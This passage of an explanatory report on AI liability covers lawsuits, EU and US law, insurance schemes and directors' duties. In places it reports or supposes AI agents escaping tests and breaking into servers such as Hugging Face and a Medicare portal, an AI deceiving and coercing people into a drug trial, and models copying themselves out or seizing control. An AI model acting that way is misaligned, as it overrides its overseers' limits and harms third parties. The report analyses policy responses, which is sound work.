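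Even in the ransom version, where the user has plainly broken the law, the hospital would depend on its claims against the two companies, because the user may be abroad, unknown or penniless.

Contracts can then move the cost between those companies. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The hospital can still sue the developer because it never signed that contract, but the operator that signed it may be unable to recover any of its own losses from the developer, even if only the developer could have fixed the model. Another Future of Life Institute model bill would void contract terms that move a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

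Pearson (2026) would go further and shield end users from negligence claims, arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable for the usual rules to work well. The debt collector would benefit only a little, since the claim against him is already weak. The shield would be harder to justify for a user who gave an agent passwords it did not need.

### What American courts have decided

The most important ruling so far came in a suit by the mother of a Florida boy who killed himself after talking to chatbots made by Character Technologies. The company argued that its chatbot was a service rather than a product. In May 2025 a federal judge let product liability claims proceed because they concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas the chatbot expressed, as Moody's explains in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. The judge also declined,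 at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other courts are free to disagree with it. The ruling's reasoning would help the hospital, since breaking into a server is even less like expressing an idea.

*St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* raises the question of whether a developer is liable when users misuse its model to harm someone. The plaintiff alleges that an AI chatbot altered photographs of her into sexual images at users' request. She sued only the developer, claiming strict product liability, negligence and public nuisance, among other things. The court had not ruled on these claims by February 2026, when Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* described the case.

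The suits over this summer's agents are at an earlier stage. The public interest group that sued OpenAI in September relies on California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting that case, citing its technical report and its decision to slow down. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. These cases and California's own suit could greatly affect OpenAI's conduct, but penalties or an order won by a state would not establish what a hospital can recover for a week of cancelled operations.

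### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

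The hospital could not use the directive, because only natural persons can claim. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for such purposes. A patient injured because the hospital had to postpone her operation could sue the developer and the operator.

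She would have to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them, but several rules would help her.

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
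- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The rule on complexity will probably make the most difference in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true. American civil courts already accept a fact if it is more likely than not.

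Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party, such as a user, also contributed to the damage. The developer of a defective agent therefore could not avoid liability by blaming a criminal who used it. A manufacturer has a defence if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can remove this defence. If a company keeps updating its software, the defect must have been undiscoverable for the whole time the product was under the company's control. A developer that hosts its own model would therefore struggle to rely on the defence by showing only that nobody could have discovered the defect at release.

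A company is not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor supplied for use, so the directive would not cover an accident during internal testing.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, including for businesses. It abandoned the directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, so European hospitals depend on national law. French law generally compensates financial losses caused by fault, while German law often does not, so a developer could owe far more for the same accident in France than in Germany.

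### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals from October 2026 deal directly with agents. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The hospital is such a third party, but how much it would gain depends on whether the final bill addresses financial losses as well as fault.

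Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced, but Hawley's press release says only that the senators announced it. The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to MeriTalk. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

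In the hospital's case, the developer would almost certainly have reason to know, because frontier developers test their models for hacking ability. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in a negligence case. Hawley's earlier outline referred to "reckless" design, but the announced standard for developers sounds closer to ordinary carelessness, which is an unusually low bar for a crime. The bill's civil part could help the hospital considerably. The existing hacking act counts revenue lost through an interruption of service as a loss, so a claim built on it might recover the $34 million whose recovery is doubtful under negligence law.

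Two older proposals are broader.

| Proposal | Status | Basis of liability | What it would change for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Harm by a developer's agents | Easier to sue the developer |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced, October 2026 | Reckless hacking damage for operators, missing safeguards for developers | A claim under hacking law without proof that anyone meant to break in |
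| AI LEAD Act | Introduced, September 2025 | Defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranty, strict liability | No dispute over whether the agent is a product |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Negligence, strict liability and warranty | Financial harm counts |

The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would apply even to harm that happened before it passed. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* calls this a possible fairness problem. Retroactive liability also could not deter that earlier harm, because the developers have already acted.

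Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The hospital could then collect the full $40 million from whichever company could pay, and the two companies would have to divide the cost between themselves.

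None of these proposals is law. Trahan's has perhaps the best prospects in the House, where her party will have a majority in January, but it would face the same risk of a veto as other AI bills.

### What vague rules cost

Until Congress or the courts settle these questions, companies have to guess. A small operator that cannot tell whether it would owe $40 million may decide not to sell agents to anyone who deals with hospitals, even if the risk is slight. A developer may instead assume that courts will blame the user, or that a verdict is years away, and skip precautions that are well worth their cost. A clearer rule could improve both decisions by making the operator more willing to sell and the developer more careful.

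The most worrying effect is that, as Ramakrishnan argues, the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to do so. If a tester at the hospital's developer wrote in March that the agent sometimes breaks into servers that refuse it access, and the accident happened in June, her memo would be strong evidence that the developer foresaw the harm. A cautious lawyer might prefer that she had never run the test. American courts generally do not let victims use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but that rule does not cover tests run before the accident.

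Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful and say that good safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. Records help a developer that fixed the problems it found, but hurt one that found a danger and released the model anyway. When a developer orders a test, it does not know whether the resulting record will help or hurt it.

Strict liability would ease this problem, because the hospital would not need to prove what the developer knew. The developer would have to pay whether or not it knew of the risk, so it would have no reason to avoid finding out. But it would still have a reason to hide that its agent was responsible at all. Services Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI told it. Strict liability would therefore work better alongside a duty to warn victims.

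Aviation law offers a partial solution. Congress bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, though they can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for reports to an AI safety office would let developers write frankly while preserving victims' right to sue.

A clear liability rule can still be a bad one. The Fulcrum summarises a proposal under which developers would bear no responsibility when a third party misuses their tools. Every company would understand that rule, but it would give developers less reason to make their agents refuse to help criminals, and the developer is often the only party that can do that for every user at once.

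### A safe harbour for certified developers

Ball would give similar protection only to developers that earn his proposed private certification by meeting a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would have a safe harbour from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Other laws, such as consumer protection statutes, would still apply, and a developer that acted recklessly or deceitfully would lose the protection. Ball does not want to abolish tort law. His separate draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), is meant to "clarify and reinforce the common law".

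Certification would let a developer know what to do before release instead of learning it from a jury years later. A certifier could also update its standard much faster than courts decide cases. But in the ransom version of the hospital's case, a certified developer would owe nothing, and the hospital would have to recover its money from the operator or the criminal.

Critics object that a safe harbour removes the reason to do better than the standard. Suppose the certified developer has added the $3 million control, and criminals cause all of the remaining $4 million of yearly harm. A further precaution would halve that harm for $1 million. Under strict liability the developer would take it because it would save $2 million in damages, but inside the safe harbour it would save nothing by doing so.

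A developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence either, so Ball's defenders could answer that negligence has the same weakness. But a court in a negligence case can decide afterwards that the whole industry's standard was too low, as one did with the tugboat's radio. A safe harbour takes that power away, so it depends much more on certifiers keeping their standards up to date.

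A study of small aircraft gives the idea some support. In 1994 Congress ended most of the manufacturers' liability for such planes once they were 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that planes had fewer accidents after passing this age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. But pilots risk their own lives, whereas the user of an AI agent may lose nothing when it damages a stranger's server. The planes were also already built, so the study offers little evidence about how a liability shield affects design.

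A weaker reward for certification would avoid the worst of the problem. Courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let victims prove otherwise. California's SB 813 already makes an audit relevant but not decisive evidence, and a presumption would go further. The developer would get some certainty, and a victim such as a hospital could still win by showing that the standard omitted a cheap and obvious precaution.

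Neither version would have made much difference to this summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The agents responsible were working for OpenAI itself, so there was no customer misuse for a safe harbour to cover.

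## Can liability deter a disaster too large to pay for?

A frontier developer could pay the hospital's $40 million without much trouble, but it could not pay for a pandemic. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), and someone might use an AI system to spread a worse virus.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) concludes that a judgment-proof company, one that can't pay the full damages, takes on some activities too risky to be worthwhile for society and carries them out with too little care.

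Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and training its next model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A $200 million precaution would halve that chance (all these figures are invented). On average, the precaution saves:

- society: 0.05% × $1 trillion = $500 million
- the developer: 0.05% × $50 billion = $25 million

The precaution is well worth its cost to society, but the developer will decline it.

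Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company owes nothing under negligence. If victims could always prove carelessness, the precaution would save the developer its whole average loss of $50 million, rather than half of it as under strict liability, but that is still far too little to make the precaution worthwhile. The developer would have to be worth more than $200 billion to take the precaution under negligence, and more than $400 billion under strict liability.

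Some developers are worth more than that. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On these figures, its owners have enough to lose that they would pay for the precaution. But a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 would cost more than 11 times that valuation. Victims might also collect much less than the company's valuation. Trout points out that the value of AI start-ups lies largely in algorithms, reputation and staff, which creditors can't easily sell after a bankruptcy.

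### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes charging developers for the risk of a disaster when a smaller accident happens. Courts would add punitive damages, beyond compensation for the victim's loss, if the accident revealed a risk too large to insure.

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can sue for their injuries, but their case also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive and coerce people and could have done something far worse.

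Suppose that the trillion-dollar disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening and a small accident of this kind has a 10% chance. The developer could pay $50 billion towards the disaster, which leaves $950 billion unpaid. Multiplied by the 0.1% chance, the expected unpaid harm is $950 million. To collect that much on average from an accident with a 10% chance of happening, a court would have to add $9.5 billion to the damages for the accident.

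If the $200 million precaution halves both risks, it now saves the developer

0.05% × $50 billion + 5% × $9.5 billion = $500 million

This equals what society saves by avoiding the disaster, so the developer takes the precaution.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The surcharge *S* in a particular victim's case is

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

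*N* is the average harm for which nobody could collect damages, here $950 million. *C*ₚ is the victim's ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the total ordinary damages expected from the developer's conduct. With a 10% chance of one accident, *C*ₜ is a tenth of *C*ₚ, so the first fraction is 10. The last fraction compares how closely this accident and the average accident are linked to the disaster. It is 1 here because there is only one kind of accident, so the surcharge is $950 million × 10, or $9.5 billion.

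A court would have to be careful with *C*ₜ. Weil defines it as expected harm, but then suggests that a court could estimate the harm the system has actually done. That works for a model that causes many small accidents, since the actual total will be close to the expected one. But for a single accident that might never have happened, using actual harm would make the surcharge only $950 million. The developer would then save $72.5 million by taking the precaution, which is still not enough to persuade it to do so.

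### When small accidents are a poor guide

The surcharge works as intended only if the same precaution reduces the risk of both small accidents and the disaster. Suppose the developer can instead buy a $50 million filter that prevents nine in ten small accidents but does nothing about the disaster. With the surcharge fixed at $9.5 billion, the filter saves $855 million on average, so the developer buys it. The more expensive precaution would then save only another $72.5 million, so the developer leaves it out. The disaster remains as likely as before, and the filter prevents most of the small accidents that would have served as warnings.

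Weil is aware of this danger. His formula sets larger surcharges for accidents with a high "elasticity", which measures how far precautions against an accident also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected harm from the accident also halve the risk of disaster, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

The formula also raises the surcharge as accidents become rarer, so the filter should not save the developer any punitive damages. But if the small accident has a 1% chance of happening, the surcharge has to be $95 billion, and the developer, which has only $50 billion, is judgment-proof for the small accident too. In this example, the developer can pay the surcharge only if the small accident has at least a 1.9% chance of happening, making it at least 19 times as likely as the disaster.

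So the remedy depends on fairly frequent small accidents that warn of a larger one, as Weil acknowledged in an article for LawAI. This summer's intrusions suggest that today's agents cause such accidents when developers lose control of them. But a terrorist who uses a model to make a virus might cause no small accidents before the attack.

### Would courts award such sums?

American courts would probably not award $9.5 billion under current law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on a disaster that didn't happen. He thinks judges have the power to change both rules, but not for AI alone, so legislation is more likely.

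A statute might not be enough, because the Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be valid if they exceeded a single-digit multiple of the victim's ordinary damages. If the small accident were the hospital's $40 million loss, a $9.5 billion surcharge would be almost 240 times the ordinary damages. A surcharge of nine times those damages would be $360 million, and the precaution would then save the developer only $43 million. In 2007 the court added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's surcharge is based almost entirely on possible harm to such people.

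A jury would also have to estimate how likely the disaster was. Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR could study particular routes to catastrophe and estimate whether the model is capable of each one and how likely the model would be to take it. Adding up the expected harm from these routes would give a minimum figure for *N*. The jury would have to use what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model, and ignore what the accident later revealed.

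Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such estimates would vary widely from court to court, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm. The example supports this worry. If a jury put the chance of disaster at 1% instead of 0.1%, the surcharge would bankrupt the developer. At 0.01%, it would be $950 million, too small to make the developer take the precaution. Experts could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened.

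Weil still argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be central to AI policy, rather than just fill gaps until regulation arrives. His strongest point is that a developer usually knows its own precautions best and would look for the cheapest effective ones if it had to pay for the risk. That advantage depends on courts pricing the risk roughly correctly.

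### Compulsory insurance

Few companies would insure fully against a disaster they could not pay for. In the example, 95% of the premium for $1 trillion of cover would pay for harm that the developer would never bear. A law could make the developer buy the cover anyway. The premium would be $1 billion, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. It would fall to $500 million if the developer took the precaution, so the developer would take it.

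This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium stays at $1 billion whatever the developer does, and the developer has even less reason to be careful than before, because the insurer now also pays the first $50 billion. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell's example is a nuclear company whose insurer can't tell how well it trains its operators. A law could instead require minimum assets, but Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that this can shut out companies whose activities are worthwhile.

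Weil would require more insurance as a model's dangerous abilities grow. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover the model before training or releasing it, which would help even if the developer's own managers underrated the risk. He was still promoting the idea in a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February.

But no insurer could sell $1 trillion of cover. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion, and that American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus for all the risks they cover. With $20 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own $50 billion, the precaution would save the developer and its insurer a combined $35 million only.

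Premiums are therefore unlikely to be enough, but insurers have other ways to influence a client:

- They can inspect the company and make it follow a safety code as a condition of cover.
- They can exclude a dangerous practice from the policy, or refuse to pay if the company breaks its terms.
- They can make the company bear part of each loss.
- They can pay for research that benefits all their clients. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings.

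Insurers do not always use these tools well. Critics cited by Trout have found insurers charging too little to win customers, accepting superficial compliance and encouraging clients to hide information.

The oil industry provides better evidence. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers buy bonds to cover environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market, mostly small companies with poor environmental records, and environmental results improved. Output at the largest fifth of producers did not change. A similar rule for AI might therefore affect small developers more than the leading ones.

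### Could insurers regulate frontier developers?

Trout used to treat judgment-proofness as the main problem that insurance could solve, but concluded in a 2025 paper on frontier AI that other distortions matter more. If OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident, Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently. A start-up that is losing money may worry much more about falling behind its rivals than about a rare disaster. Founders may be too optimistic, and a company that pays for safety research can't stop competitors from benefiting from it. An insurer has no stake in which of its clients wins the race, so it could hold them all to the same minimum standard.

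The case for compulsory insurance is weak for what Trout calls product accidents, which hurt customers. For example, an AI coding agent might introduce a fault into a client's software that shuts down the client's business. The client can switch to another developer or demand a guarantee, and insurers already sell cover for some accidents of this kind.

Rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders are different, because the victims have no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it. Trout's example was a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, although they did far less damage and there is no sign that they copied a model out.

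For these risks, Trout recommends a narrow insurance requirement for a few leading developers. They would share one specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a financial reason to make the others more careful, and the insurer could fund research that no single company would pay for. The law would bar developers from relying on an insurer they solely owned, because that would leave the risk inside the company.

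A mutual could turn into the kind of cartel that opponents of an antitrust exemption fear. It would also have few clients and no history of catastrophic claims, so its first premiums would be largely guesswork. But the proposal depends much less on accurate premiums than on whether the mutual can inspect its members and refuse to insure a careless one. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

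### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has had a scheme for insuring against rare disasters since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants. The table shows its layers for large reactors, with the amounts in force since 2024.

| Layer | Who pays? | How much? |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance bought in advance | The plant's insurers | $500 million per site |
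| Pooled payments after an accident | The operators of all large reactors | About $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% for legal costs |
| Harm above the cap | Congress promises to consider further compensation | No fixed amount |

The first two layers add up to about $16 billion, and the operators' liability stops there.

Supporters see this as protection for the public, because victims of a serious accident don't have to prove negligence and money is available quickly. After Three Mile Island, insurers helped evacuated families almost at once and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The pool also gives every operator a stake in how safely the others run their plants.

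Critics call the cap a subsidy, since operators would otherwise have to risk their companies or buy more insurance. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor, but Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. Both estimates depend on the chance of a very large accident, which nobody can measure well. Kierans and colleagues add that capping liability does not limit the harm itself. In 2016 Japan's government expected compensation for the Fukushima disaster to reach ¥7.9 trillion, then about $70 billion, more than four times what the American scheme would provide.

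The act seems to have done more to compensate victims than to make plants safer. The government used to promise to cover some of the operators' liability for a fee, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power, which, as Trout notes, gave operators no reward for running a plant carefully. Congress added the pool in 1975, but operators set up their peer review body only after Three Mile Island. Trout thinks they waited partly because the pool collects money after an accident, so another operator's carelessness costs them nothing until then.

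Oxford Law Blogs describes a similar proposal for AI, under which frontier developers would share any damages that one of them could not pay. If five developers were worth $50 billion each, the $200 million precaution would save them $125 million together. That is five times what one developer would save alone, and it gives the other four a good reason to watch the fifth, but it is still less than the precaution costs.

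A cap would have the opposite effect. If Congress limited a developer's liability to $16 billion in return for joining such a pool, the precaution would save that developer only $8 million. A cap makes sense if Congress mainly wants to help an industry grow, but frontier AI has had no trouble attracting investment.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Many AI losses fall under insurance policies that do not mention AI. A general liability policy might pay if an AI agent in a machine injures someone, and some cyber policies might pay if a badly built agent causes a data breach. American courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour, so insurers may be covering more AI risk than they intended.

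Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from their liability cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer that adopts them can refuse claims it might have had to pay under the old wording.

Other insurers, including Munich Re, Chubb and start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo, offer insurance for AI risks, and some AI companies promise to pay their customers' legal costs in copyright cases. Trout found that by late 2025 the new policies covered only small and medium-sized product accidents. Ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one claim. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI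 risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay 0.03% of a trillion-dollar loss.

Broader liability could make insurance more expensive for everyone. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises the cost of insuring them by more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is serious for ordinary accidents, since many people already have health or property insurance, but weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt those insurers too.

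### When no court could act

Nobody could sue after human extinction, or after AI systems had taken control from people. Weil's surcharge might still deter such a disaster if smaller accidents came first. Without them, deterrence would require the developer to pay before anything went wrong.

Trout proposed a way to do this in 2024. The government would charge developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. In the example, a fee equal to the average unpaid harm would be $950 million, and the precaution would cut it to $475 million. That $475 million saving, added to the $25 million the developer already saves, gives the same incentive as Weil's surcharge without requiring an accident or a lawsuit. The government could spend the money on safety research. For extinction, the scheme would in effect be a tax, because nobody would be left to compensate.

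The government would estimate the risks by surveying experts, including the developers. It would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards people for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so too. Developers would have a reason to play down the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. But the method only compares experts' answers with one another, so it could miss a mistake that most of them shared, and nobody could check their estimate against past extinctions.

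The fee would also be enormous even for a tiny risk. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then carry a fee of $80 billion. The $50 billion developer could not pay it, so charging it would amount to forbidding the training run.

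## What do directors owe, and to whom?

The $200 million precaution against a trillion-dollar disaster would save society $500 million on average, but it would save the $50 billion developer only $25 million. The developer's directors decide whether to spend the money, either themselves or through the managers they appoint.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware law, directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means acting in good faith in the company's interest rather than their own.

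Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted properly if they informed themselves and had no personal stake in the decision, even if it turned out badly. Delaware also lets companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do. A shareholder who wants damages from a director therefore usually has to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

These duties cover danger to the public only if it could also hurt the company, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. The investor James McRitchie tried to change this by suing Meta's directors, arguing that most shareholders own shares in many companies, so they lose if one company profits by damaging the rest of the economy. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of these cases, dismissed his suit in 2024, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular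 company. By the same reasoning, the duties would not cover a shareholder's personal safety, such as protection from an engineered virus.

But the business judgment rule protects cautious boards as well as reckless ones. Directors who spent the $200 million could say that a serious accident would ruin the company's reputation, and a court would be unlikely to question them. Delaware law permits most precautions but seldom requires them.

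### The duty of oversight

Directors can also breach their duty by failing to pay attention. *Caremark* (1996) involved a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings it important information. He also wrote that such a claim is possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

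The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty if they either:

- completely fail to set up any system for reporting and controlling risks, or
- set one up and then consciously ignore it, for example by disregarding serious warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Either way, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. The court classed this as disloyalty, so the usual protection for careless directors does not apply. The directors in *Stone* still won because their bank had a reporting system, even though the system had failed and the bank had paid $50 million for not reporting suspicious transactions.

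In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, whose ice cream had given people listeria and killed three of them. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the problem. The directors argued that the company was subject to federal food rules and inspections, but the court found that this did not show any effort by the board itself. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the directors needed their own way of hearing about it. The case settled for $60 million, and a similar suit against Boeing's directors also survived a motion to dismiss and settled.

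In January 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day. Shareholders of McDonald's alleged that its head of human resources had ignored sexual harassment and committed it himself. The judge ruled that officers must watch for warning signs in their own areas and report them upwards, but are liable only if they act in bad faith. A few weeks later the judge dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings.

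Most oversight suits fail early. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf and must show why the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. The shareholder also needs detailed facts before a court will order the company to hand over its files. Shareholders may inspect some records first, but since 2025 Delaware has mostly limited them to formal documents such as board minutes and board papers. They would not normally see an engineer's messages about odd network traffic unless a board paper included those messages. If the suit succeeds, the damages go to the company, not to the people the company harmed.

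The closest precedent for AI may be a shareholder suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The shareholders alleged that a board committee had received a briefing on cybersecurity and never passed it on to the full board. In 2022 the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business but dismissed the suit, reasoning that the directors had not knowingly let the company break the law and that poor oversight was not bad faith. The judge left open the possibility that directors could be liable in an extreme case.

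### When a board hears that a model is dangerous

Suppose a developer's head of security tells the board that test agents have twice reached the internet. She recommends stopping the tests for a month, which would delay the next model.

If the company's published safety plan promises to keep test agents contained, carrying on could violate California's SB 53. The fine would be small, but Delaware courts do not treat knowingly breaking the law as a business judgment, even when it is profitable. A judge made this point in 2011 about the coal company Massey Energy, after an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Directors can therefore put their own money at risk despite the small fine, if the company's promise was specific enough for a breach to be clear.

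A court order could have the same effect. Shareholders of Meta accused its leaders of letting the company violate a 2012 federal privacy order. The case reached trial in July 2025, and the defendants settled for $190 million. If California wins an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, OpenAI directors who knowingly let the company ignore it would face a similar risk.

Now suppose that no law or promise forbids the tests. The directors question the head of security for an hour and decide to continue because a rival is close behind. Even if the agents later caused a catastrophe, the directors would almost certainly not be liable, because the law judges how they reached the decision and they heard the head of security out first.

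The directors would be at greater legal risk if they had never arranged to hear about such tests, because the risk of a dangerous model is at least as central to a frontier developer's business as the risk of listeria is to an ice cream maker's. The quarterly reports from the anonymous staff channel that SB 53 requires make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know, and a shareholder could probably ask to see those reports.

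The head of security might have breached her own duty under the McDonald's ruling if she had kept the warning to herself. If OpenAI's account is right, the ruling would probably not apply to the people who led its response on 5 July, because they did not understand the warning and so could not have consciously ignored it.

No shareholder appears to have brought an oversight suit over a dangerous frontier model by early December 2026. Anthropic faces a suit over catastrophic harm, but *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as advocacy organisations. Until recently, the leading start-ups' shareholders were mostly founders, staff and large investors, who had little wish to sue. Anthropic's listing on 19 November brought in many more potential plaintiffs. But Delaware law requires plaintiffs to have owned shares when the alleged failure happened,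 so people who first bought in November cannot sue over the summer's intrusions.

### Public benefit corporations

Some developers have changed their structure to give the public's interests more weight. The table compares who can enforce these arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Who can enforce it in court? |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh the public's interests | Shareholders with 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less |
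| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake choose directors | The company and some long-standing shareholders, under the terms of 2023 |
| OpenAI's foundation and safety committee | A charity appoints the directors, and its committee can stop a release | The foundation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| White House accord | A board committee oversees safety controls | Nobody |

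Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

This lets directors buy the $200 million precaution openly for the public's sake, without having to argue that it will pay for itself, but it doesn't oblige them to. A court would ask only whether the directors were informed and free of conflicts, and whether any sensible person could have approved their decision. Members of the public can't sue. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to the public.

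Anthropic's listing has greatly reduced the stake shareholders need to sue over how directors balance competing interests. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, counting only shares already issued. Before the listing, shareholders would have needed 2% of the company, or $22 billion at that price. Now they need $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,000 at the offer price. The legal test would still be lenient toward directors, and shareholders who won would probably get a court order rather than damages.

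A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI did so in 2024, CNBC reported.

### Anthropic's trust

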